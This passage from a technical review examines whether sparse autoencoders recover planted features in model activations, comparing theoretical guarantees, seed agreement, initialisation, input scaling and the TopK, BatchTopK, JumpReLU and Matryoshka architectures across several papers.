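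Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, replaced this worst case with a probabilistic one. They assumed independent features with non-negative, bounded strengths. Interference from such features has an average that the encoder can predict, and subtracting the mean of the data removes it. Their encoder computes

ReLU(wᵢ · (x − mean of x) + average strength of feature i)

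They proved that these codes are probably close to the true ones when the atoms have length 1 and low coherence, and that the guarantee gets stronger as the features get sparser.

They then tested it with 200 features in 180 dimensions, each active on 2% of inputs, so four were active at a time on average. They counted a coefficient as an error if it was off by more than 0.1, and weighted active and inactive features equally in the error rate. With the true dictionary and low coherence, the error rate was 0.21%, but with highly coherent atoms it rose to 45.75%. Finally, they trained an autoencoder on 50,000 activations without giving it the dictionary. Nearly all the learned atoms had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the planted ones, and the error rate in the codes was 1.61%.

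The autoencoder recovered both the dictionary and the codes with several features active at once. This is a clear success, but the data were easy. There were hardly more features than dimensions, and by the counting rule about 31 dimensions would have been enough for the codes.

### Does recovery need extreme sparsity?

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In their setting, each feature is independently zero with probability S and positive otherwise. The autoencoder uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no biases, so f = ReLU(Wx) and x̂ = Wᵀf. Its loss is only the reconstruction error.

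Cui and colleagues' first theorem concerns features arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, patterns that Elhage and colleagues had seen in small networks. Cui and colleagues claim that using the planted directions as atoms minimises the loss for any value of the sparsity S. If so, the correct dictionary is available at every sparsity, and the failures are in the codes. They describe two such failures, shrinking and vanishing.

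In the example of shrinking, one feature lies on its own axis and two others point in opposite directions along a second axis. The three features have true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which shrinks the largest strength from 1.0 to 0.2. This code produces exactly the same activation as the true one, with fewer active features. The opposite features had already partly cancelled in the activation, so no method could do better from it.

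Their example of vanishing uses the three directions 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Part of the loss is again unavoidable, because subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. A good sparse solver would return (0.4, 0.2, 0). The autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it loses a recoverable 0.1 from the first strength and 0.2 from the second. The encoder therefore causes some of the loss, but less than a comparison with the original strengths suggests.

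The theorem also appears to be wrong for these three directions. When two of the features are active with strength 1, the activation has length 1, but both readings are only 1/2, and the reconstruction has half the right length. When one feature is active alone, the reconstruction is exact. Lengthening all three atoms slightly therefore reduces the error on two-feature inputs in proportion to the change, but increases the error on single-feature inputs only in proportion to the square of the change. So the planted atoms can't be optimal if features ever appear together at similar strengths. The published proof shows that the reconstruction errors average to zero and derives from this that the loss is at its minimum, but errors can average to zero without being small. The theorem holds for opposite pairs, because their reconstruction is exact.

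The positive result, recovery as S approaches 1, relies on almost every nonempty input having exactly one active feature. For that, n(1 − S), the expected number of active features among n, must be far below 1. An S near 1 isn't enough to ensure this. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, each feature is off 99.4% of the time, but an average input still has 20 active features.

It also requires that no two planted directions have a positive cosine. In d dimensions, at most 2d nonzero directions can satisfy this, or 200 in 100 dimensions. Among thousands of random directions, about half of all pairs have a positive cosine, so a bias-free ReLU encoder whose rows point along the planted directions would switch on about half of its latents in response to a single feature. Ordinary sparse autoencoders avoid this with biases, thresholds or TopK, but the encoder that Cui and colleagues analyse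 has none of these.

The paper supports the point that a simple encoder can return the wrong codes when several overlapping features are active, even if its atoms are right. It doesn't establish the broader, less believable claim that recovery in general needs extreme sparsity. Experiments by Arpit and colleagues and by Conjecture, with four and five features active on average, contradict that claim for the dictionary.

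Cui and colleagues try to narrow the gap between the reconstruction error and the error in the code by weighting the dimensions of the activation differently in the loss. Let r be the true code minus the recovered one. If the atoms are correct, the reconstruction error is ‖Dr‖², while the error in the code is ‖r‖². A dictionary D that shrinks r can therefore give a small reconstruction error even when the code is wrong. The restricted isometry property would prevent this for sparse r. Dimensions that mix many features should get less weight, but nobody knows which those are on real data, so Cui and colleagues use variance as a guide and give more weight to dimensions with higher variance.

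They tested this on 200 features in 20 dimensions, with directions learned by a small network. As the features got sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them on average, as the theory predicts. When the features were less sparse, the weighted version had a lower code error than the ordinary one, with about the same reconstruction error. But at most 40 directions in 20 dimensions can have no positive cosines between them, so the test could have met the theorem's assumptions only if the network left out at least 160 features. Each latent may also have responded to fewer features partly because fewer were active.

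The weighting raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The gain is modest, and partly random autoencoders can also do well on this type of score. The weighting should make little difference with randomly planted directions, because thousands of them give every dimension nearly the same variance and therefore nearly the same weight.

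### When runs agree on the atoms but not on the codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) set a weaker goal than recovering the true features. They call an autoencoder identifiable if two training runs on the same data learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the atoms. Two runs that disagree can't both have recovered the true features, and agreement can be measured on real models.

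Their first theorem shows that a fixed dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. For k = 2, the construction starts with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and adds two more in the same plane, along (1, κ) and (κ, 1) for some κ between 0 and 1. Either pair can represent every point in the plane exactly, so an encoder that uses one pair can switch to the other without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

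This is an existence proof that relies on a very unusual dictionary, whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace however many dimensions the activations have. With 40 active latents and 768-dimensional activations, thousands of atoms would have to lie in a 40-dimensional subspace, which random planted features don't do. The theorem refutes the assumption that a stable dictionary is enough for stable codes, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders are unstable, which would have to be tested by experiment.

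The second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly determined. Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property so that the dictionary has to nearly preserve lengths only on sets of atoms formed by combining the supports of any two inputs. As in the crossing-planes argument, they also require each atom to be the only one shared by some pair of supports. Finally, strengths must vary, and the reconstruction error must be small on every input. Any two autoencoders that meet these conditions must nearly agree, and the difference between them shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

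After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak. Inputs that share a support in one autoencoder may be split among many supports in the other, and the strengths must still vary enough within the resulting groups. They repaired the proof with a stronger assumption. The repaired version helps show which conditions matter, but its error bound is too strict for a trained autoencoder to meet. By a rough estimate, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active, the bound is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than the activations.

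Nelson and colleagues also built iSAE, which changes a TopK autoencoder in two ways. It uses a rule called AbsTopK, which keeps the k coefficients that are largest in absolute value, so they can be negative. It also adds a penalty when the atoms with the 2k largest readings on an input are far from perpendicular. A further version, iSAE-ME, replaces the single encoder pass with five steps, each correcting the code from the step before.

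The synthetic data had 4,096 features in 768 dimensions with 40 active, which requires about 370 dimensions by the counting rule. The feature directions were random in one version and clustered in a harder one. The table gives two measures of agreement between training runs, first the average cosine between matched atoms and then the overlap between the sets of active latents (those active in both runs as a share of those active in either).

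| Model | Random directions | Clustered directions | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.81 / 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.38 |

On random directions, the reconstruction error was 0.447 for TopK, 0.318 for AbsTopK and iSAE, and 0.001 for iSAE-ME. These scores can be used to compare runs, but they don't measure how well the learned dictionary matches the planted directions. Still, it would be hard to reconstruct such data almost perfectly with 40 atoms per input without the true dictionary, so iSAE-ME very probably found it.

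Much of the improvement over TopK comes from a mismatch between TopK and the data. The planted strengths could be negative, and an autoencoder with only positive coefficients needs two atoms for each such feature, or 8,192 in all, but TopK had only 4,096. The data also made the encoder's task easier. Nelson and colleagues drew a normal random number for every feature and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so every active feature had a strength of at least about 2.6, and very few exceeded 4. The encoder therefore never had to detect faint features among much stronger ones.

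The evidence for the new penalty is weaker, and the five-step encoder seems to have mattered more. The penalty made no difference on random directions and helped somewhat on clustered ones. On the clustered directions, iSAE-ME had the best agreement between runs, even though its atoms were as far from perpendicular, by the paper's own measure, as those of AbsTopK, which has no penalty.

The ranking changed on Pythia-160M. iSAE-ME again had the lowest reconstruction error, 0.148 against 0.166 for TopK, but its runs agreed least on both atoms and active latents. AbsTopK's runs agreed most, but it reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, iSAE had the most consistent codes and iSAE-ME the least. The models all scored between 0.906 and 0.909 at detecting known concepts in Pythia-160M with simple classifiers.

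Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability of iSAE-ME to optimisation, since its encoder is expressive enough to reconstruct well. If they are right, training can miss the best dictionary, depending on where it starts, even when that dictionary is unique.

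## How the starting point of training affects recovery

Training starts from random atoms and improves them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A sparse autoencoder's loss isn't shaped like a single bowl (convex), so different starts aren't guaranteed to lead to equally good answers. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, can end with different dictionaries.

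### Why training can get stuck

Swapping two atoms, along with their latents, leaves the loss unchanged, so two planted features have two equally good dictionaries, one in each order. Averaging these dictionaries turns both atoms into the halfway atom from the earlier example, which explained only 50% of the variance when the features were independent. The loss is therefore not convex, because the average of two best answers to a convex loss is also a best answer. It has at least two low points, with worse dictionaries between them.

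The order of the atoms doesn't matter, but training can also settle on a dictionary that is wrong. Suppose three perpendicular features appear one at a time, and the autoencoder has three latents. Two atoms lie along feature 1 and reconstruct it together, the third lies along feature 2, and no atom represents feature 3. To fix this, one of the atoms along feature 1 would have to turn towards feature 3. A small turn makes the reconstruction of feature 1 slightly worse and doesn't improve that of feature 3, because the latent's reading there is still below its threshold and it doesn't fire. Gradient descent therefore leaves the atom where it is.

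A latent learns only from the inputs on which it fires, and at the start of training its random weights determine which inputs those are.

### Guarantees for a start near the answer

Older theoretical work mostly avoids this problem by assuming a good starting point. Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2016) analysed alternating minimisation, which switches between estimating the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, this method recovers the planted dictionary and codes if there is enough data and the starting dictionary is close to the planted one.

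Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, studied an autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and whose loss is only the squared reconstruction error. The planted features have low coherence, and k of them are active at a time with non-negative strengths. They proved that if every atom starts within a distance δ of its planted feature, then with a suitable bias the right latents fire on almost every input. The distance δ shrinks somewhat faster than 1/k as the dictionary grows. Under slightly stricter conditions, the average gradient is also close to zero everywhere within distance δ of the planted features.

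A gradient near zero means that training is unlikely to move far from the planted dictionary once it is nearby, but the proof doesn't show that training would move towards it. Simulations suggested that it might, because the loss fell steadily along a random line leading to the planted dictionary. But these simulations were very easy, since their settings work out to only one or two active features per input. When Rangamani and colleagues tried about five, which is outside the range their theorem covers, the loss was flat around the planted dictionary. They suspected that the bias had switched every latent off.

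A random start also falls far short of the required closeness. With 20 active features, a distance of 1/20 corresponds to an angle of about 3 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues' data has 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. In that setting, the closest of 3,200 random atoms is typically about 70 degrees from a given feature, and the chance that a single random atom lands within 3 degrees of that feature is less than 1 in 10¹²⁰. Rangamani and colleagues did not determine whether training could get from a random start to the neighbourhood they had analysed.

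### Recovery from random weights

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can recover the planted features, for a different training algorithm and a simplified autoencoder. In the paper's generative model, each activation is a sum of at most s planted features, with non-negative strengths whose squares add up to 1. The limit s stays fixed as the total number of features, n, grows.

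The model also limits how often two features appear together. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be far below 1/√n, which is about 6% for n = 256 features. In a test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the share approached this level. Chen and colleagues prove that data meeting their conditions nearly determine the feature directions. Their definition allows splitting, where several learned atoms together represent one planted feature.

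The training algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), has no sparsity penalty and no fixed k. It controls how often each latent fires by adjusting the latent's bias:

1. Divide the latents into groups, and give each group a target frequency. The default for language models is ten groups, with targets from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%. All biases start at zero, so at first a latent fires on roughly half of all inputs.
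2. Take a batch of activations and rescale each one to length 1. Update everything except the latents' biases to reduce the reconstruction error.
3. Record how often each latent fires and its highest reading.
4. Every 50 updates, lower the bias of any latent that fires more often than its target, by a small fraction of its highest reading. If a latent fires on fewer than one input in a million, raise its bias by a small fraction of the average highest reading in its group.
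5. Keep every bias between −1 and 0, clear the records and continue.

The groups are meant to accommodate both common and rare features. The lower limit on the bias lets a few latents exceed their targets, which is necessary for representing very common features.

The recovery theorem covers a simpler version, with one group and a fixed bias, and its proof uses a smoothed ReLU. This simpler version also makes the autoencoder's output so small that the latents don't influence each other. Each update then adds a sum of the activations to a latent's weights, with each activation weighted by how strongly the latent responds to it. A latent that starts slightly closer to one feature responds more strongly when that feature is present. The sum therefore contains more of that feature than of the others, and the update turns the latent further towards it.

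Under the theorem's conditions, every planted feature very probably gets its own latent, with a cosine close to 1, after a fixed number of updates. The planted directions must be random, and the learning rate must be large enough. Every feature has to be nearly as common as the most common one, and reasonably strong on a fair share of the inputs that contain it. The target frequency p has to be well above 1/n, but well below both d/n, where d is the number of dimensions, and roughly 1/√n. (The last limit is lower for some distributions of strengths.) Finally, the number of latents M must be at least about

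M ≥ n (1/p)^(1/h²)

where h is the strength a feature reaches on a fair share of its inputs.

This last condition is extremely hard to meet. If exactly s features are active at a time, all with equal strength, then h² = 1/s and the formula becomes n(1/p)ˢ. For 384 features with three active and a target of 1%, meeting the condition takes about 400 million latents. For 3,200 features with 20 active and the same target, it takes more than 10⁴³.

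The theorem requires so many latents because it relies on some random latents starting out pointing slightly towards each feature. Once there are more than about n³, each feature has a latent that starts closer to it than to any other feature. For 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, that latent would start with a cosine of only about 0.2 with its feature, whereas the result of Rangamani and colleagues requires a cosine close to 1.

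Chen and colleagues' experiments needed far fewer latents than this formula gives, at most about three per feature in the tests they compare with it. They attribute the difference to interaction between latents. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for it, and the remaining error no longer pulls other latents towards the same feature. This interaction probably makes training practical, but the theorem proves recovery in a setting that leaves it out.

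The experiments also tested uneven data, with 384 features in 100 dimensions and half the features rarer than the rest. With a single group, recovery dropped significantly once the rare features appeared less than 30% as often as the common ones. With several groups, the autoencoder still recovered quite a few of the rare features when they appeared less than 10% as often. Grouping gave no clear advantage when half the features were weaker instead of rarer. These data were otherwise easy, since only three features were active at a time in the test of rare features, and about 29 dimensions would have been enough by the counting rule.

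Chen and colleagues then trained autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In these tests, which did not measure recovery, GBA reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK with the same number of active latents, and better than an L1 penalty or a single group. Changing GBA's settings had fairly little effect, provided there were at least ten groups and the highest target was high enough.

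The substitute was to compare three runs with different seeds and count the latents that had a close match in both other runs. GBA was more consistent than TopK, but the L1 penalty, the oldest of these methods, was more consistent than GBA in three of four comparisons. The comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents, ranked by how distinctive or how strong their responses were. That is about 200 or 33 of 66,000 latents, too few to say much about the dictionary as a whole.

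### How much do different seeds agree?

Interest in how random seeds affect the features learned grew after Paulo and Belrose (2025) published *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Song and colleagues report that the overlap in features between runs can be as low as 30% for standard autoencoders.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat agreement between seeds as a main measure of quality, and that high agreement is achievable. They trained several kinds of autoencoder with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and compared dictionaries by the average absolute cosine similarity between matched atoms. TopK scored about 0.80, among the highest, whereas Chen and colleagues found it the least consistent of the methods they compared. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Song and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise agreement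 and scored the whole dictionary, while Chen and colleagues scored a small selection of latents in a different model.

The average of 0.80 also combines very different results for common and rare latents. Latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their matches, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Matches with a higher cosine also seem to be closer in meaning. A language model compared written explanations of the matched latents and gave pairs with a cosine above 0.58 an average similarity of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

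Song and colleagues used planted features to test how agreement between runs relates to recovery. With 16 features in eight dimensions, agreement rose and levelled off along with true recovery. This is weaker evidence than it looks for the standard autoencoder, because its recovery was close to chance, and two sets of random atoms would agree with each other about as well as either would match the planted features.

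When the dictionary size did not match the number of planted features, recovery was higher than agreement between runs. With 160 atoms for 80 planted features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement was only 0.77. Every run found the planted features, but the spare atoms differed between runs, so low agreement does not necessarily mean that recovery failed. With 80 atoms for 800 features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60, but this recovery score leaves out the 720 unmatched features.

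Choi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that autoencoders trained from different seeds agree more when they recover the true features better. They varied the number of planted features from 3,072 to 12,288, and the features' frequencies from equal to very uneven, and trained several kinds of autoencoder in each of the 16 settings. Agreement between seeds correlated with true recovery at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. If the same relationship held for language models, researchers could estimate recovery without knowing the true features.

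Choi and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish recovery. One reason is that their settings ranged from almost complete recovery to almost none. A measure can correlate highly with recovery just by separating these extremes, without being precise enough to judge a single autoencoder.

A more serious problem is that every run can make the same mistake. In one version of the experiment with colours and shapes, almost every autoencoder learned the diagonals, which the L1 penalty favoured because the features always appeared in pairs. Choi and colleagues switched their planted features on independently, so their autoencoders were unlikely to share this kind of mistake. The correlation of 0.90 therefore comes from data on which agreement between runs is unusually trustworthy.

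Duplicate atoms can also inflate agreement. Choi and colleagues' own method, which optimises the codes for each input, includes a penalty to keep atoms that fire together from becoming too similar. Without this penalty, dictionary agreement on the image model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the dictionary's 12,288 atoms were duplicates, and removing them lowered the agreement.

### Autoencoders that stay near their random start

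Training might also barely move an autoencoder from its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random autoencoders on real activations, keeping some parameters at or near their starting values. One version freezes the atoms completely. Another freezes the encoder's weights, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each atom can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

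The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a known concept. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
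|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In significance tests by Korznikov and colleagues across three model layers, full training was better than the restricted versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Their claim that the restricted versions match full training is therefore too strong. Still, the gaps in probing are small given how much of the restricted networks' structure is left random, and soft-freezing the atoms did not reduce performance in causal editing.

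Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may be in a "lazy training" regime, in which small adjustments to random weights produce most of the improvement. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU autoencoder they examined explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms were still close to their starting directions. The results were similar after 10%. This shows that the autoencoder achieved good reconstruction before most atoms had moved far, but not that the atoms stayed close to their starting directions for the remaining 90% of training.

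The soft-frozen version is the main test of this idea. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature direction lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. The soft-frozen atoms therefore almost certainly can't line up exactly with a particular feature.

An autoencoder with soft-frozen atoms can still learn a good deal about the features, because its atoms can get much closer to them than random atoms would. A soft-frozen atom that has moved as far as it is allowed consists of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction that training can set. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so the perpendicular part can point almost straight at the feature. The atom then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas the best of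 73,728 random atoms would reach only about 0.09.

A stricter cosine limit of 0.95 shrinks the free part to 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so these two scores depend little on the atoms' exact directions.

The encoder can still learn when the decoder atoms are frozen. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so a latent can become a good detector of a concept even if its atom points in a random direction. Freezing the encoder is therefore a more revealing test for these scores, and it lowered them more than freezing the atoms did. With frozen encoder weights, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while the average score with full training was 0.90.

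None of this is strong evidence that ordinary training leaves the atoms near their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues offer lazy training only as a hypothesis.

### Choosing a better start

The initial weights don't have to be completely random. Gao and colleagues, for example, initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder direction initially matched its decoder direction. This was one of the steps they took to prevent dead latents.

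Korznikov and colleagues compared two ways of drawing random directions for the frozen parts. One made every direction equally likely, and the other favoured directions along which real activations vary most. Favouring high-variance directions raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 for the frozen atoms in the table, but lowered it from 0.48 to 0.11 for the frozen encoder. A plausible explanation is that it helps for atoms to point where variance is high, but encoder directions that all favour the same high-variance part of the space give similar readings and so distinguish inputs poorly. Since the frozen parts couldn't learn, the comparison doesn't show which starting point would be better for ordinary training.

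Training can also start from a dictionary that another method has already trained. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on their planted data learned atoms pointing in substantially wrong directions. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between optimising the codes and the dictionary, did better on small problems but also failed when there were many features. Classical dictionary learning reached the same score whether it started from a trained autoencoder's atoms or from random ones.

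Training an autoencoder first gave classical dictionary learning no useful head start. The starting point may still matter, because the autoencoder's atoms pointed in the wrong directions and so did not meet the conditions of the local guarantees. The result suggests that a dictionary with low reconstruction error can be no better a starting point than a random one.

### Rescaling the inputs

Changing the scale of the inputs can matter as much as changing the starting weights. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studied this near a model's readout, the final linear step that turns activations into scores for the possible outputs. A readout can amplify some directions far more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, the same error before scaling counts 10,000 times as much in the first direction. An autoencoder trained on the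 scaled data therefore concentrates on the amplified direction, even though scaling doesn't change the information in the data.

Xiao and Wilson planted 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time, and used a readout whose largest amplification was 100 times its smallest. They trained TopK autoencoders with and without the readout's scaling. They then mapped the learned atoms back to the original space and scored them by the average signed cosine between matched directions.

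| Where the features were planted | Trained on scaled data | Trained with the scaling removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the readout's scaling | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| After the readout's scaling | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Recovery was best when training used the same coordinates as the planted features. By a rough estimate, random atoms would score about 0.5 on this measure, so the autoencoders trained in different coordinates had learned almost nothing about the planted directions. In a related test with features planted before the scaling, removing the scaling raised recovery from 0.506 to 0.913.

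Some of the effects of scaling may fade with longer training. In a test on a language model with a small set of output labels, Xiao and Wilson found that more training cut the reconstruction gap between the two kinds of coordinates from 0.0198 to 0.0016. Recovery could still differ between them even when reconstruction is similar.

The experimenter can undo the scaling on planted data because they know the original coordinates. Nobody knows which coordinates would suit a language model's features, and removing the scaling there could make recovery worse.

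## Four architectures on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Feature recovery can depend heavily on the activation rule. In Korznikov and colleagues' main synthetic experiment, TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted features, while three other kinds of autoencoder recovered practically none from the same data.

An average input contained 20 of the 3,200 features. Their strengths were log-normal, so most were moderate and a few were very large. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while the other had a long tail of firing rates, with a few common features and many rare ones, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. Features switched on independently in both versions. The group set the autoencoders' width to the true number of features and their sparsity to the true L0.

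The other three architectures were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs each activation several times, using a larger part of its dictionary each time. The one in this test used BatchTopK's activation rule and reconstructed from the first 50%, the first 80% and all of its latents.

### Results

With equal firing rates and a cut-off of 0.8, BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 features, Matryoshka found one, and JumpReLU did about as badly. Chance can't explain BatchTopK's three matches, because a random direction in 100 dimensions essentially never comes that close to a given feature, so BatchTopK can find some planted features in these data.

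With long-tailed rates, TopK fell to 43% and the other three rose to between 7% and 9%. All four recovered only the more frequent features. Matryoshka found slightly more mid-frequency features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

An earlier abstract of the paper reported that autoencoders "recover only 9% of true features" despite explaining 71% of the variance. The abstract listed by the ICML conference corrects this claim to cover only three of the four architectures. It excludes TopK, whose result on the equal-rate data is one of the best in this literature.

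Even wrong atoms can produce high explained variance when there are 3,200 of them in 100 dimensions. If the atoms are drawn at random, without using the planted features, the best one has a cosine of about 0.34 with an activation and removes about 12% of its squared length. A solver that does this 20 times, each time picking the best atom for what is left, would explain roughly 90% of the variance, more than the 67% that BatchTopK reached on the equal-rate data.

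### Does a limit on every input help?

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because a hard limit on every input leaves less room for other solutions. BatchTopK limits only the average number of active latents, and an input that gets enough of them can be reconstructed without the right atoms. Positive combinations of at most 100 out of 3,200 random atoms can reproduce any activation in 100 dimensions exactly.

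A small example shows how BatchTopK might get this result. Suppose the four largest readings on one input are 10, 9, 8 and 7, and those on an input half as strong are 5, 4.5, 4 and 3.5. With k = 2, TopK keeps two readings from each input. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across both inputs, all of which come from the stronger one. The weaker input gets no latents, so the autoencoder learns nothing from that input about which atoms it needs.

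*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) offers some support for the idea that tighter limits help. It used a small network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. At a cut-off of 0.9, TopK autoencoders with 128 atoms recovered all 22 in every run with k = 4, but only 23% with k = 9 and 11% with k = 13, although reconstruction error fell by about half between k = 9 and k = 13. Roughly 11% is also what 128 random atoms would be expected to score. But autoencoders with an L1 penalty, which have no fixed limit per input, showed a similar drop in recovery as more latents became active. Much of the effect therefore came from the average number of active latents, which Korznikov and colleagues kept the same for all four architectures.

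Their follow-up raises a harder problem for the explanation. They ran the four architectures on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, which has correlated features and much more room for them. The table gives explained variance, then the mean best cosine between planted and learned directions.

| Architecture | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 / 0.644 | 0.947 / 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 / 0.322 | 0.891 / 0.489 |
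| JumpReLU | 0.844 / 0.441 | 0.889 / 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 / 0.309 | 0.840 / 0.375 |

TopK again recovered the features best, so its advantage isn't confined to 100 dimensions. It also had the best reconstruction, which is what training rewards. The looser rules' failure therefore looks more like training that got stuck or stopped too early. If they had failed because they allow wrong dictionaries that reconstruct just as well, they should have matched TopK on explained variance.

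The reconstruction results are also the opposite of those on language models, where Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK consistently reconstructed activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B better than TopK did. Either something about the synthetic data makes BatchTopK hard to train, or these BatchTopK runs were poor.

### What else could separate TopK from BatchTopK

The difference must arise during training, because dictionary recovery compares only the atoms and doesn't depend on how the autoencoder selects latents afterwards. *BatchTopK: a simple improvement for TopK SAEs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that swapping the two rules after training gives poor performance in both directions. The encoders therefore seem to adapt to the rule they train with.

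Poorly chosen training settings are the most ordinary explanation. Korznikov and colleagues don't state how long they trained the synthetic autoencoders, and their appendices report no tests of other training lengths, learning rates or widths for these runs. A learning rate that suits TopK may not suit JumpReLU, which learns its thresholds from an approximate gradient. By comparison, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to two million training steps on a much easier problem, with 100 features in 50 dimensions and five active at a time. The simplest check would be to train BatchTopK for ten times as long at several learning rates and see whether the number of matches rises from three to around 3,000.

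Another possibility is that a threshold shared between inputs works badly when there is this much interference. If all strengths were 1, an activation with 20 active features would have a length of about 4.5, and the interference along any one direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.45. An encoder reading along the true atoms would then have only about seven active features among its 20 largest readings. (It's remarkable that TopK found nearly all the directions anyway. Presumably the false alarms involve different features each time and largely average out.)

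Interference also grows in proportion to the length of the activation vector, so a threshold that suits a weak input produces many more false positives on a strong one. TopK's cut-off varies with each input, BatchTopK's is the same for the whole batch, and JumpReLU's thresholds don't depend on the input. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference formally using an equivalent optimisation problem, in which TopK has a separate penalty on active latents for each input and BatchTopK has one penalty for all inputs in a batch.

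This would explain why the three architectures without a separate cut-off for each input were the ones that failed. It would also explain why TopK and BatchTopK could do equally well in a space with more dimensions. Choi and colleagues report dictionary recovery of about 0.98 for both in one of their 768-dimensional settings, where interference is weaker. An easy test would be to rescale every activation to the same length before training. If BatchTopK then recovered the features, its earlier failure was probably caused by differences in strength between inputs, though the test wouldn't show whether those differences acted through the threshold or by giving strong inputs too many latents.

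A per-input limit isn't always an advantage. In other settings that Choi and colleagues tested, with more planted features, TopK's recovery collapsed, while a ReLU autoencoder, which has no such limit, maintained its recovery for longer.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success an artifact of the simplified setting, because partly frozen TopK autoencoders score about as well as trained ones on real activations. That conclusion doesn't follow, because those scores are poor tests of recovery and don't show whether TopK recovers a language model's features. And if the artificial data are too odd for TopK's success to count, it's hard to see why the failure of the other three architectures should count much more.

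### Why squared error favours frequent features

No architecture did well on rare features, and part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it is active and is perpendicular to all the others. If no atom represents it, the squared error is 1 on each input that contains the feature and 0 on the rest. Its contribution to the average loss is therefore just its frequency:

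- A feature on 1 in 20 inputs adds 0.05.
- A feature on 1 in 100,000 inputs adds 0.00001.

Learning the common feature reduces the error 5,000 times as much as learning the rare one. A latent that reduces the error on the common feature by 0.02% lowers the loss as much as one that learns the rare feature perfectly. Since the error grows with the square of the strength, the rare feature would have to be about 70 times as strong for learning it to reduce the error equally.

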